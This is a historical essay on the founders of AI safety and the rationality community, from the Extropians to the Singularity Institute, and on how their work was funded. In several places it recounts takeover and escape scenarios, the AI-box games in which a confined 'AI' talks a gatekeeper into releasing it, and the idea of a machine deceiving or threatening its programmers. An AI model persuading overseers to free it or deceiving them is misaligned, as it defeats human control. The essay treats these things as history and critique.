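# The founders of AI safety and the rationality community, and how their work has been paid for

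## What AI safety and rationality are, and who can pay for such work

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, above all catastrophic harm from very capable systems. The rationality community, whose members call themselves rationalists, is a loose network of people who study and practise better reasoning. It formed from 2006 onward around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. AI safety and the rationality community share many founders. Several of them met in the 1990s on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group that wanted technology to extend human life and ability far beyond present limits. Hardly anyone paid for either at first. By 2026 the money had come in turn from private patrons, a university benefactor, technology investors, one large foundation, cryptocurrency fortunes and shares in AI companies.

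### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His definition doesn't specify what such an intellect runs on or how it might be built. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) counts a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The paper uses an example of Bostrom's to show why even a modest goal is hard to state safely. If someone tells a very capable machine to make one million paperclips and then shut down, the machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep counting and to take over more and more resources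 to count better.

Alignment is only part of safety, since a system that faithfully serves a poisoner is aligned but dangerous. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger is the power superintelligence would confer and the dangerous technologies it would make easily accessible, whether or not the machine slips out of control. On that view, much alignment work speeds up the arrival of the capabilities people fear, so its funders are also paying for some of the danger.

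An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) derives the concept by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal, a recession in one country is local, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global, but all three are endurable. An existential risk is both global and "terminal", meaning that the disaster would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Humanity could therefore survive an existential catastrophe.

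Bostrom also treats risk as relative to what people know at the time. His first man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, before which some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to act on their best estimate of the risk, and that estimate was not zero.

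### Why people who feared machines studied human judgement

Someone had to settle the question about the atmosphere by calculation, and get it right, before anyone set off a bomb. Most safety engineering relies on learning from failures. When a bridge falls, investigators find out why, and the next bridge is better. Bostrom argues that this method fails against existential risks because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors."

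Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, turned to psychology because, if no one can repair a mistake afterwards, the outcome depends on the quality of the judgement beforehand. Psychologists had spent more than thirty years measuring how poor that judgement often is. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) starts by observing that few people want to destroy the world, so "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake." The rest of the chapter lists the likely mistakes. For example, people who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood in recent memory as the upper limit of what they need to worry about. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so Yudkowsky expects people to underrate the chance of one.

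In another experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who began this line of research, asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a separate group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can never be more probable than one of them alone. Yudkowsky uses the result to argue against elaborate reassurances about why some technology will be safe. It applies equally to an elaborate story in which a machine deceives its makers, escapes and kills everyone.

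An experiment that Yudkowsky reports suggests that learning about a bias does not cure it. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city had been negligent in not hiring a watcher for a drawbridge. Of those who were told only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who were also told that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. With an explicit warning against hindsight, the figure was still 56%. If a warning does so little, better judgement must come from practice or better procedures, and the rationalists later put a good deal of effort into both.

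The argument depends on the premise that the first serious failure would also be the last. Critics answer that weaker systems will fail earlier, in ways that people survive, and that engineers will learn from those failures, as they do in other fields. Yudkowsky replied in his 2023 TED talk that training which makes a weak system behave well does not generalise well to one that is smarter than its trainers. *AGI Ruin*, an earlier essay of his on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares alignment with the history of neural networks, whose builders used a complicated and fragile component for decades before they found that a much simpler one worked better. He thinks people would find the simple solutions to alignment too if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he doubts that they will have them on the "first critical try". AI companies have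 meanwhile released successive generations of flawed systems and corrected many of the flaws, which gives the critics some support. But none of those systems was powerful enough for its failure to be final, so the premise is still untested.

### Precursors

People feared a takeover by machines long before a community organised around that fear. The English novelist Samuel Butler called for war on the machines in 1863. Among scientists, Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, told BBC radio listeners that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

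In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described how two problems could combine to make control of machines fail. Machines act faster than people can follow, so human criticism may arrive too late to do any good. They also carry out the purpose their makers actually gave them, which may be only "a colorful imitation" of the one the makers wanted. If a factory's owner programs it to make as many bottles as possible, the unsold stock may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also came close to the argument about a single fatal mistake. A machine that learned when to launch nuclear weapons could not learn from real wars, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning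 differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points while the nation was destroyed.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes alongside Turing during the Second World War, added the idea that gave the later movement its urgency. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", he wrote, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument doesn't establish how fast each round of improvement would follow the last, and this became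 one of the main disagreements among the founders.

Good was hopeful in 1965, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, at 82, for an award ceremony where nobody read it out. In the note, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over.

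By then Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, had brought the idea to a wider public. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that confinement would not work. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you do, he argued, then given years of your own time you would surely find some "helpful advice" that led them to let you out. He thought laws would fail too, since any country that held back would leave the economic and military advantage to others. Burden and colleagues recall that the astronomer Martin Rees, who took other threats to civilisation very seriously, placed Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe".

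None of the four founded an organisation to work on the problem. Good came closest. In a 1970 passage reprinted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), he hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980 and wrote that "an association for considering it should be started." All four men drew university salaries for other work, and could publish a warning and then return to their mathematics. Anyone who wanted to work on the question full time needed another source of income.

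### Six ways to pay for the work

Such work is hard to sell. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction whether or not they paid for it, so Bostrom concluded that the market might supply too little of this work. Results are also hard to show, because nobody can point to a catastrophe that a research group prevented the way a disease charity can count the patients it treated. Funders therefore have to rely unusually heavily on trust in the people and their reasoning, and it matters a great deal which funders trust them.

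| Source of support | Who can end it | How fast | What the worker must produce to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own savings or an unrelated job | The worker, or the employer in the other job | When the savings run out, or after a notice period | Nothing for the research; the other job takes the hours |
| A patron | One person | With the next cheque | Nothing fixed, as long as the patron keeps faith |
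| A tenured university post | The university, for serious misconduct or in a financial emergency | Slowly, after formal proceedings | Teaching and administration; before tenure, publications |
| Project grants to a university | The funder, or the university that employs the staff | Usually at the end date, commonly two to five years away | The research in the proposal, and progress reports |
| General support from a foundation | The foundation's staff or board | Usually at renewal, commonly after one to three years | Evidence that the organisation as a whole is worth its cost |
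| Salary or shares from an AI company | The company | A salary, in most of the United States, on the same day; vested shares stay with the worker | Work that the company finds useful |

Tenure gives by far the most security. Good's salary at Virginia Tech was higher than the university president's, and his speculations about machines did not endanger it. But universities grant tenure for publications in an established field, and for decades AI safety had no journals. Tenure also protects only one person, so a professor who wants colleagues has to find the money for them elsewhere. A patron can agree over dinner to fund someone with no degree or publications, but can change their mind just as quickly.

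When a funder gives a university a project grant, the university is the legal recipient. It employs the researchers, takes a share for overheads and applies its own hiring rules, so a research group can have money in its account and still lack permission to spend it. The grant also ties the group to its proposal. If a foundation gives an institute $300,000 to study the safety of one kind of system, and after six months the staff decide that another kind matters more, they must finish the first study or ask to change the terms. General support is a grant that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission, including rent, an accountant or a new idea. But the funder is then judging the whole organisation, and a refusal to renew threatens all of it. The danger is greatest where one foundation supplies most of a field's money, as happened after effective altruism, a movement that looks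 for the most effective ways of doing good, brought in a very large donor.

AI companies pay best, and their safety staff can work directly on the most capable systems. But employees who own shares have a financial reason not to conclude that the company should slow down. They can also sell those shares and use the money to fund other people's work.

Much of the evidence about these arrangements comes from Form 990, the annual return that most tax-exempt organisations in the United States must file with the tax authority and show to anyone who asks. A charity uses it to report its income, its spending, its mission and the pay of its directors and best-paid staff. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as MIRI was then called, gave its mission for the years 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial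 Intelligence". The institute changed the entry in 2007. The returns therefore help to date its shift from aiming to build such a machine to mainly warning about it.

The form leaves large gaps in the public record. Public charities may remove their donors' names from the public copy, although private foundations must list the grants they make. A research institute inside a British university does not file the form. A charity has up to ten and a half months after the end of its financial year to file, so the public information is always well out of date.

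### The founders, and who tells their story

Five people appear throughout this history. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and made existential risk an academic subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 and wrote most of the essays around which the rationality community formed. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, started Overcoming Bias and became Yudkowsky's most persistent opponent on the speed of an intelligence explosion. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, worked at Bostrom's institute on human enhancement, copying brains into software, and global catastrophes. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, worked there on how people might keep control of an AI system more capable than themselves.

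Whether any of them should be called a "founder" can be disputed. Burden and colleagues write that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, but *Timeline of AI safety* also lists Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel as founders. The ideas are even harder to trace to a single origin. Muehlhauser follows them through a century of essays and novels and concludes that they did not appear "all at once in the minds of a Few Great Men". Some people also reached similar conclusions apparently without drawing on the group's work, including the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who discussed the risks of advanced AI at length in a 2004 book.

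Most of the people who have written this history also took part in it. Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute when he compiled his list of early ideas. Burden and colleagues are researchers in the field whose growth into "a rigorous, academic discipline" they describe. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, by Beard and Torres, is less sympathetic and traces the study of existential risk to an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian view of the world. But Beard works in the field, and Torres left it to become one of its harshest critics. Insiders know things that nobody else recorded, but they also choose what to include. One reader complained beneath Muehlhauser's list that it was "cherry picked", since it left out the many qualified people who found the idea implausible. The reply was a request for examples from before 1993. The request was fair, but few could meet it, because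 people seldom publish refutations of an idea that almost nobody holds.

Claims about money can be partly checked against the charity's tax returns. An officer signs each return under penalty of perjury, unlike a memoir or blog post, so the return deserves more trust where they differ about a sum or a date. Returns contain almost nothing about why a donor gave or stopped giving, and the participants' own accounts are often the only evidence of those reasons.

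## 1988 to 2000: the Extropian mailing list

The mailing list where several of the founders met grew out of a magazine with a first print run of 50 copies. Max O'Connor, an English philosophy graduate, had promoted cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In the late 1980s he moved to California for a doctorate, where he and another graduate student, Tom Bell, started the magazine, *Extropy*. *The Extropian Creed* dates the first issue to August or September 1988. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, O'Connor defined extropy as "the extent of a living or organizational system's intelligence", along with other signs of vigour. Bell took the name T. O. Morrow, and O'Connor became Max More because, as *The Politics of Transhumanism* quotes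 him, his goal was "always to improve, never to be static".

More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1990 or 1991 (accounts differ), and the email list opened in 1991. *The Subculture*, a chapter of a book draft, describes a community that grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, had its own handshake, and liked to dress up as space colonists. Its politics were libertarian. McClellan (1995) reported in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, that the Extropians wanted to privatise the oceans and the air.

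Robin Hanson joined the list when it opened, Nick Bostrom in 1995, and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the mid-1990s, as a teenager. Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology, also took part. Stuart Armstrong came to the subject later. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* also names Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, who worked on digital money before Bitcoin. The early subscribers had agreed to keep their posts private, so the public archive begins only in 1996.

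Hardly any money was involved. In May 1998 More announced in *META* that the list would split in two. Anyone could stay on the open half, but the "select" half was only for paid-up members of the institute. People could renew their membership by telephoning More or emailing him their credit card details. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalled that this was before Silicon Valley "gave millions to organizations that grew out of our ...".

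### What the members argued about

Members often discussed uploading, which means copying a human brain into software, and most saw it as a way to avoid death. Hanson treated it as a problem in labour economics in *If Uploads Come First*, which *Extropy* published in 1994. An employer could train one upload and then run ten thousand copies. Competition among the copies would push wages down towards the cost of the computers they ran on, even while the economy grew very fast.

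Drexler used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Such machines might make goods almost free and repair frozen patients. They might also multiply out of control and consume the living world, a scenario nicknamed "grey goo".

Hanson also proposed a market for betting on disputed claims, so that people would lose money when they were wrong. He called it idea futures, and economists now call it a prediction market. Traders buy and sell a coupon that pays $1 if a claim turns out true and nothing if it turns out false. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30 per cent that the claim is true, and anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying.

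The list's best-documented argument was about the singularity, Vernor Vinge's name for the moment when superhuman intelligence arrives and the old rules stop applying. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that the idea had come up in thousands of conversations, but people rarely stayed on one point long enough to test it. So in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment, including I. J. Good, Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the list held an open debate from 6 to 20 September.

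Hanson's own contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* attacked the step from smarter machines to explosive growth. He asked readers to imagine an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter, over and over. Suppose that the first round takes a month, that the task never gets harder, and that the engineer's speed rises with its intelligence. Each round then takes 1/1.01 as long as the one before, and the total time for infinitely many rounds is

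1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months.

Intelligence would become infinite in under eight and a half years. But if each round of improvement were also 1% harder than the last, every round would take a month and intelligence would grow at a steady 1% a month. If the difficulty rose faster than that, growth would slow. Hanson thought the easy improvements would come first. He noted that average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating, and that better computers had made chip engineers more productive without speeding up progress in chips.

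More doubted that a machine as intelligent as a person would soon produce a much more intelligent one. He pointed out that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not done so. A machine that thought faster would still have to wait for the results of experiments. Sandberg argued that no small group was likely to get far ahead of everyone else, because a broad advance needs specialists in too many fields. Even with the first nuclear weapons, the United States had not been able to stop other countries from building their own.

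Yudkowsky took the other side. He expected a "seed" AI, far less capable than a human at the start, to rewrite itself, get better at doing so, and finish in perhaps a fraction of a second. In the thread *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) told Hanson that the singularity was "a real event that happens to a civilization", and that Vinge had merely noticed it. Hanson (1998) asked which known growth processes, such as evolution, cities, scientific progress or learning programs, counted as evidence. If none did, he wanted a concise statement of the theory. Yudkowsky offered one sentence predicting a very fast climb from about five times human intelligence to billions of times, and added that the reasons for believing it required technical knowledge. In a further post, Hanson (1998) answered that he had enough technical knowledge, and that a technical argument would need definitions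 of "rapidly" and "short time".

Hanson made the stronger argument in this exchange, because Yudkowsky made a claim about speed without saying what quantity would change or at what rate. But Hanson's evidence came from people and economies, which cannot rewrite their own designs, so it did not rule out a different result for a machine that can.

### Foresight, the World Transhumanist Association and SL4

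Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology. It published guidelines for developing the technology safely, including a rule against machines that could copy themselves in the wild, well before anyone could build one. It also held gatherings for its supporters. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky's design document *Coding a Transhuman AI* was "rushed out in time for the Foresight Gathering" of May 2000. At the gathering, he discussed starting an organisation for AI with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, and the three founded the Singularity Institute that July.

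Bostrom wanted transhumanism to be respectable. In 1998 he and David Pearce, a British philosopher who hoped that biotechnology could abolish suffering, founded the World Transhumanist Association as a more academic and less libertarian alternative to the Extropians. Bostrom wrote its *Transhumanist FAQ* with help from more than fifty people. The association also published the peer-reviewed *Journal of Transhumanism*, which included a paper by Hanson on the singularity.

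Yudkowsky found the Extropians too passive. In February 1998 he described them as a distinct culture that was useful to the singularity because it encouraged researchers and brought in recruits. In 1999 he wrote that a futurist "sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals" (Yudkowsky, 1999). By then he had started a mailing list for Singularitarians, people who meant to bring the singularity about. In his announcement, *LIST*, he asked applicants he didn't know to explain why he should be begging them to join.

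The Extropian list's most important successor was the SL4 mailing list, whose first email went out on 6 February 2000. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how futuristic an idea a person could consider without alarm. Members were supposed to take superintelligence for granted and debate what to do about it.

### What the founders lived on

Nobody paid any of these people to work on the risks of AI. Hanson had worked on artificial intelligence for Lockheed and NASA before he earned a doctorate in social science at Caltech in 1997. In 1998, while he argued about the singularity, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, was paying him to study health policy at Berkeley, and he signed his posts "RWJF Health Policy Scholar". He became an assistant professor of economics in 1999.

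Bostrom was a student for most of the decade. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) lists degrees or courses in philosophy, mathematics, logic, physics and computational neuroscience, and writes that Bostrom fitted transhumanism into "what little spare time he had". Bostrom finished a doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000, then took a post at Yale and later a postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford. Sandberg was completing a doctorate in computational neuroscience in Stockholm. He then worked on an exhibition that explained the brain to everyone "from kindergarten kids to professors", as he told Ough.

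Yudkowsky had no degree and no research job. Ough writes that he quit high school to teach himself, but Yudkowsky says his schooling ended after the eighth grade, before high school. The other founders could support themselves while treating AI as a sideline, whereas Yudkowsky had more time for it and more need of a sponsor. Finding money was part of his plan. The contents list of *The Plan to Singularity*, which he posted to the Extropians on 1 January 2000, includes chapters on nonprofit status, opportunities for profit, and "Funding, grants, and donations" (Yudkowsky 2000, in *SITE*).

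### From hastening the singularity to fearing it

*The Plan to Singularity* aimed to create an AI industry through open-source software and to reach the singularity by 2010. Yudkowsky's earlier target was 2005, a date he had printed on T-shirts. In a note added to a later copy, he wrote that much of the plan had become obsolete once the Singularity Institute existed.

One of Yudkowsky's two reasons for haste was moral. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." He didn't know what the ultimate good was, but he thought a superintelligence would be better at working it out and achieving it, so the safest interim goal was to create more intelligence. If the machines then exterminated humanity, he believed, they would have reasons that humans would accept if they were clever enough to understand them. He saw that this argument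 assumed that moral questions have true answers that any sufficiently intelligent mind would find and obey. He conceded that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was arbitrary.

The other reason was fear of nanotechnology. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* recalls that in 1999 he forecast a nanotechnology disaster between 2003 and 2015, with a chance of human extinction above 70 per cent. In early 2001 Yudkowsky still considered AI "much less risky than nanotechnology", which he expected to end in a short war. He put the chance of survival as a product:

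P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to build AI makes it Friendly)

"Friendly" was his word for an AI with goals that are good for people. Even if each of the three factors is 80 per cent, their product is only 51 per cent. The formula assumes that humanity has no chance if nanotechnology comes first, which makes building AI quickly look safer. Another subscriber had already objected on the list that even a fairly specialised nanomachine would have more components than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead. No nanotechnology disaster had happened by 2015.

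In the same 1998 collection, Bostrom had already identified the flaw in the moral argument. He wrote that people were wrong to expect a sufficiently intelligent being to rebel and choose a worthier goal, since that tendency was at most a fact about human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. But the example did not greatly worry him, because he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a thing and thought it would take a serious mistake for a superintelligence to end up with values its makers had not intended.

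Yudkowsky described his change of mind ten years later in a series of essays. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls that in 2000 he began to wonder whether people might want an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He might have dismissed the thought as a detail, but Atkins, his first patron, was by then paying for the Singularity Institute and presumably wanted to live. Yudkowsky felt that he owed a donor honest work. By his own account, this sense of duty helped start his work on AI safety, as he began to think about how to write a morality into a machine.

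He regarded this as a precaution until 2002. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, his view changed when he compared human intelligence with natural selection and with an imaginary device in a story he was writing. He realised that all three squeeze the future "into a narrow region of the possible", and that nothing about this determines which region, so a superintelligence could pursue any goal. His old design, which sought more capability as an interim goal, would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and killed everyone in the process. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates his decision to stop and say "I'm not ready to write code" to late 2002.

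These essays are recollections, and in one Yudkowsky warns that he isn't sure of the order of events or even the year. One reader who remembered the period placed most of the change about a year earlier. The archived posts support the general direction of the change. They also show that the warning he eventually accepted had been available to him since 1998.

### Bostrom's paper on existential risk

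Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002) made the loss of humanity's future a subject of its own. It counted permanent losses of potential as existential disasters, along with extinction, and sorted these disasters into four classes, two of them named after the ending of a T. S. Eliot poem.

| Class | What happens | Some of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster | Nanotechnology used as a weapon; nuclear war; a badly programmed superintelligence; an engineered disease |
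| Crunch | Human life goes on, but can never develop into posthumanity | Exhausted resources; a world government that stops technical progress |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arrives, but a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable | One uploaded mind takes over; a superintelligence with flawed goals; a repressive global regime |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually loses almost everything of value | Evolution among posthumans erodes their values |

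"Posthuman" here means having abilities far beyond those of people today. AI appears in two of the classes because Bostrom distinguished a machine that kills everyone from one that preserves a civilisation built around the wrong goal. As an example of the first, he imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

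Bostrom's personal judgement was that it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the "bangs", his term for sudden disasters that cause extinction. He also recommended trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that superintelligence came before advanced nanotechnology. He argued that superintelligence could help to control nanotechnology, but not the reverse. Yudkowsky had already reached the same order of priority, through more frantic reasoning.

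Three of Bostrom's four classes depend on posthumanity. If people lived in peace and comfort for a million years but could never become posthuman, his scheme would count their history as a crunch. A reader who doesn't want a posthuman future has no reason to call that a catastrophe. In 2013 Bostrom replaced "posthumanity" with "technological maturity", meaning nearly the greatest possible control over nature, but the revised scheme still counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

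### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres regard this ideal of a posthuman future as the Extropians' most important legacy to today's AI movements. They call this legacy TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is a modern vision of minds spreading through the universe, and longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

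Gebru and Torres's paper *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) begins with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, a president of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. Gebru and Torres argue that later transhumanists still aimed to produce superior beings, but through individual choice and new technology instead of state control. In their account, the other six movements grew up among overlapping groups of people, who ranked human beings by intelligence and expected a technological utopia. They argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task, continues that project at the expense of people AI already harms.

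In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), Eli Sennesh and James Hughes had answered an earlier version of the argument. They object that the TESCREAL label ties together philosophies with incompatible principles, as a conspiracy theory does, and ignores the long history of transhumanism on the political left. Hughes is not neutral, since he ran the World Transhumanist Association, but he had also spent years criticising the Extropians' libertarianism. Ozy Brennan argues in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that Gebru and Torres treat quarrelling groups as one movement and mistake thought experiments for policies. The essay was published by *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism.

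The personal links and the quarrels are both well documented. The list archives contain Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky arguing with one another about central questions, such as whether an intelligence explosion would happen at all. The Singularity Institute grew out of a conversation at a Foresight meeting.

The evidence about eugenics is more mixed. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom includes among the crunches "dysgenic pressures", the old eugenicist fear that less intelligent people would have more children. He then sets the fear aside, because measured IQs were rising and human evolution is too slow to matter before other technologies arrive. In 1996 he had sent the list an email containing a racist claim about intelligence, for which he apologised in 2023. These documents establish that eugenic ideas circulated in the group and that a leading member took some of them seriously. The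 *Transhumanist FAQ*, however, rejects compulsory eugenics and defends the right of parents to choose genetic technologies for their own children. If the word "eugenics" covers such voluntary choices, it applies to much of transhumanism and also to a good deal of ordinary genetic screening.

The link to Huxley is weaker. The Extropians had a closer source for the word in FM-2030, a futurist who helped found their institute and published *Are You a Transhuman?* in 1989. Using the same word as Huxley doesn't establish that they also adopted his ideas about breeding.

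Gebru and Torres infer the last step of their argument, that a eugenic ideal drives the companies now building AI, from shared members, language and funders. To document it, they would need evidence that the people who run those companies hold the ideal and act on it. Wiener and Turing worried about machines decades before *Extropy* existed, so the worry also has sources outside the movements that Gebru and Torres group together. They also argue, independently of this history, that engineers show a product is safe by testing it for a defined use, and that a machine meant to do everything has no defined use to test.

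## 2000 to 2013: Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins, on 27 July 2000. They planned to build a superintelligent machine. The institute became a tax-exempt charity in April 2001, which made gifts from American donors tax-deductible. An announcement on the Foresight Institute's website (2001) gave the charity's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a "seed" AI that would improve itself. By 2013 the institute had sold its best-known event, changed its name and turned to mathematical research.

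### Why the aim changed

By the end of 2002, Yudkowsky no longer trusted a superintelligence to find the right goals by itself. He thought a group that built one before knowing how to specify its goals would only add to the danger, so the theory of goals had to come first.

The institute also lacked the means to build anything. It began developing Flare, a programming language for AI, in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. That April Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and very able programmers, and that he planned a book on rationality to attract them. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, estimated that a Friendly AI research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year. The institute never had that much in this period and spent much of the decade looking for supporters.

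The institute was slow to give up on building AI altogether. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it appointed Ben Goertzel, a designer of general AI systems, as director of research in 2007, and in 2008 it helped start OpenCog, his open-source project to build such a system. OpenCog remained part of the institute's work until 2010. The institute's 2013 mission statement put research, public awareness and advice first, but still included building a superhuman machine "as necessary".

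Yudkowsky also wanted to show that locking up a dangerous machine would not work. In March 2002 he played a confined AI in a text conversation with Nathan Russell, who played the gatekeeper and chose to let it out. David McFadzean did the same in July, as did Carl Shulman, later a researcher at the institute, in 2005. Yudkowsky never published the transcripts, and he later said he had lost two further games. A few secret games with volunteers are weak evidence about real machines, but they are a reason not to be certain that no argument could persuade a determined gatekeeper.

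### Creating Friendly AI

*Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky published in June 2001, was the institute's first long attempt at a theory of goals. Like Bostrom three years earlier, he argued that a designed mind need not share the human tendency to rebel. He therefore rejected lists of prohibitions like the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He thought a machine with harmful goals would look for loopholes in any rules against them, so its makers should give it the right goals from the start.

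1. The AI has one ultimate goal, Friendliness. Everything else, including its own survival and improvement, matters only as a means to that goal. If a means stops serving the goal, it loses all its value.
2. The programmers don't type in a final definition of Friendliness. The AI treats its current description as a guess about something outside itself, and treats what the programmers tell it as evidence. When they say it has made a mistake, it has a reason to listen.
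3. The AI examines how its own goals came about. If a programmer mistyped or misunderstood something, the AI can recognise an error that the programmer would want it to repair.
4. The AI looks behind the programmers' instructions for the principles that led to them, so that it depends less and less on the quirks of the people who happened to build it.
5. If the AI notices that it is improving unexpectedly fast, it pauses and consults the programmers.

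Yudkowsky expected such a machine to keep its goal while it rewrote itself. He argued that Gandhi, who didn't want to kill people, would have refused a pill that made him want to, and that an AI that wants to be Friendly would likewise reject any change that made it less Friendly.

The main objection is that the second step assumes a solution to the hardest part of the problem, which is getting the machine to treat the programmers' words as evidence about what they mean. A machine that aimed only to have them call it Friendly could succeed by deceiving or threatening them. *Creating Friendly AI* describes the difference between these two aims in English but doesn't say how to program it. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about other people's designs in 2012, when he blamed much of the difficulty of Friendly AI on the gap between benevolent-sounding instructions and algorithms that are actually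 benevolent. By then he had long regarded his own document as obsolete. But other researchers later developed mathematical versions of its suggestion that a machine should be uncertain about its goal and learn from human correction.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (May 2004), Yudkowsky turned to what a Friendly machine should try to achieve. He did not want programmers to give it their own values. If the ancient Athenians had built a superintelligence with their values, it might have preserved slavery for ever.

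Yudkowsky starts with a man named Fred who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and cares about Fred will give him box B. Yudkowsky extends this to everything a person wants. The AI would predict what each living person would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be, and if humanity had "grown up farther together".

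The AI would then judge how far it could rely on each prediction by checking how uncertain it was, whether the person's predicted wishes contradicted one another, and how far they lay from anything the person would recognise today. Next it would compare the predicted wishes of different people and act only where they strongly agreed. Blocking an action would take less agreement than requiring one. If humanity's extrapolated wish was for a different procedure, the AI would adopt that one instead. Yudkowsky also considered a last check, in which one person would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the AI off but not otherwise change what it did.

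He hoped this would give people less reason to fight over who programmed the first superintelligence, since everyone's wishes would count no matter who built it.

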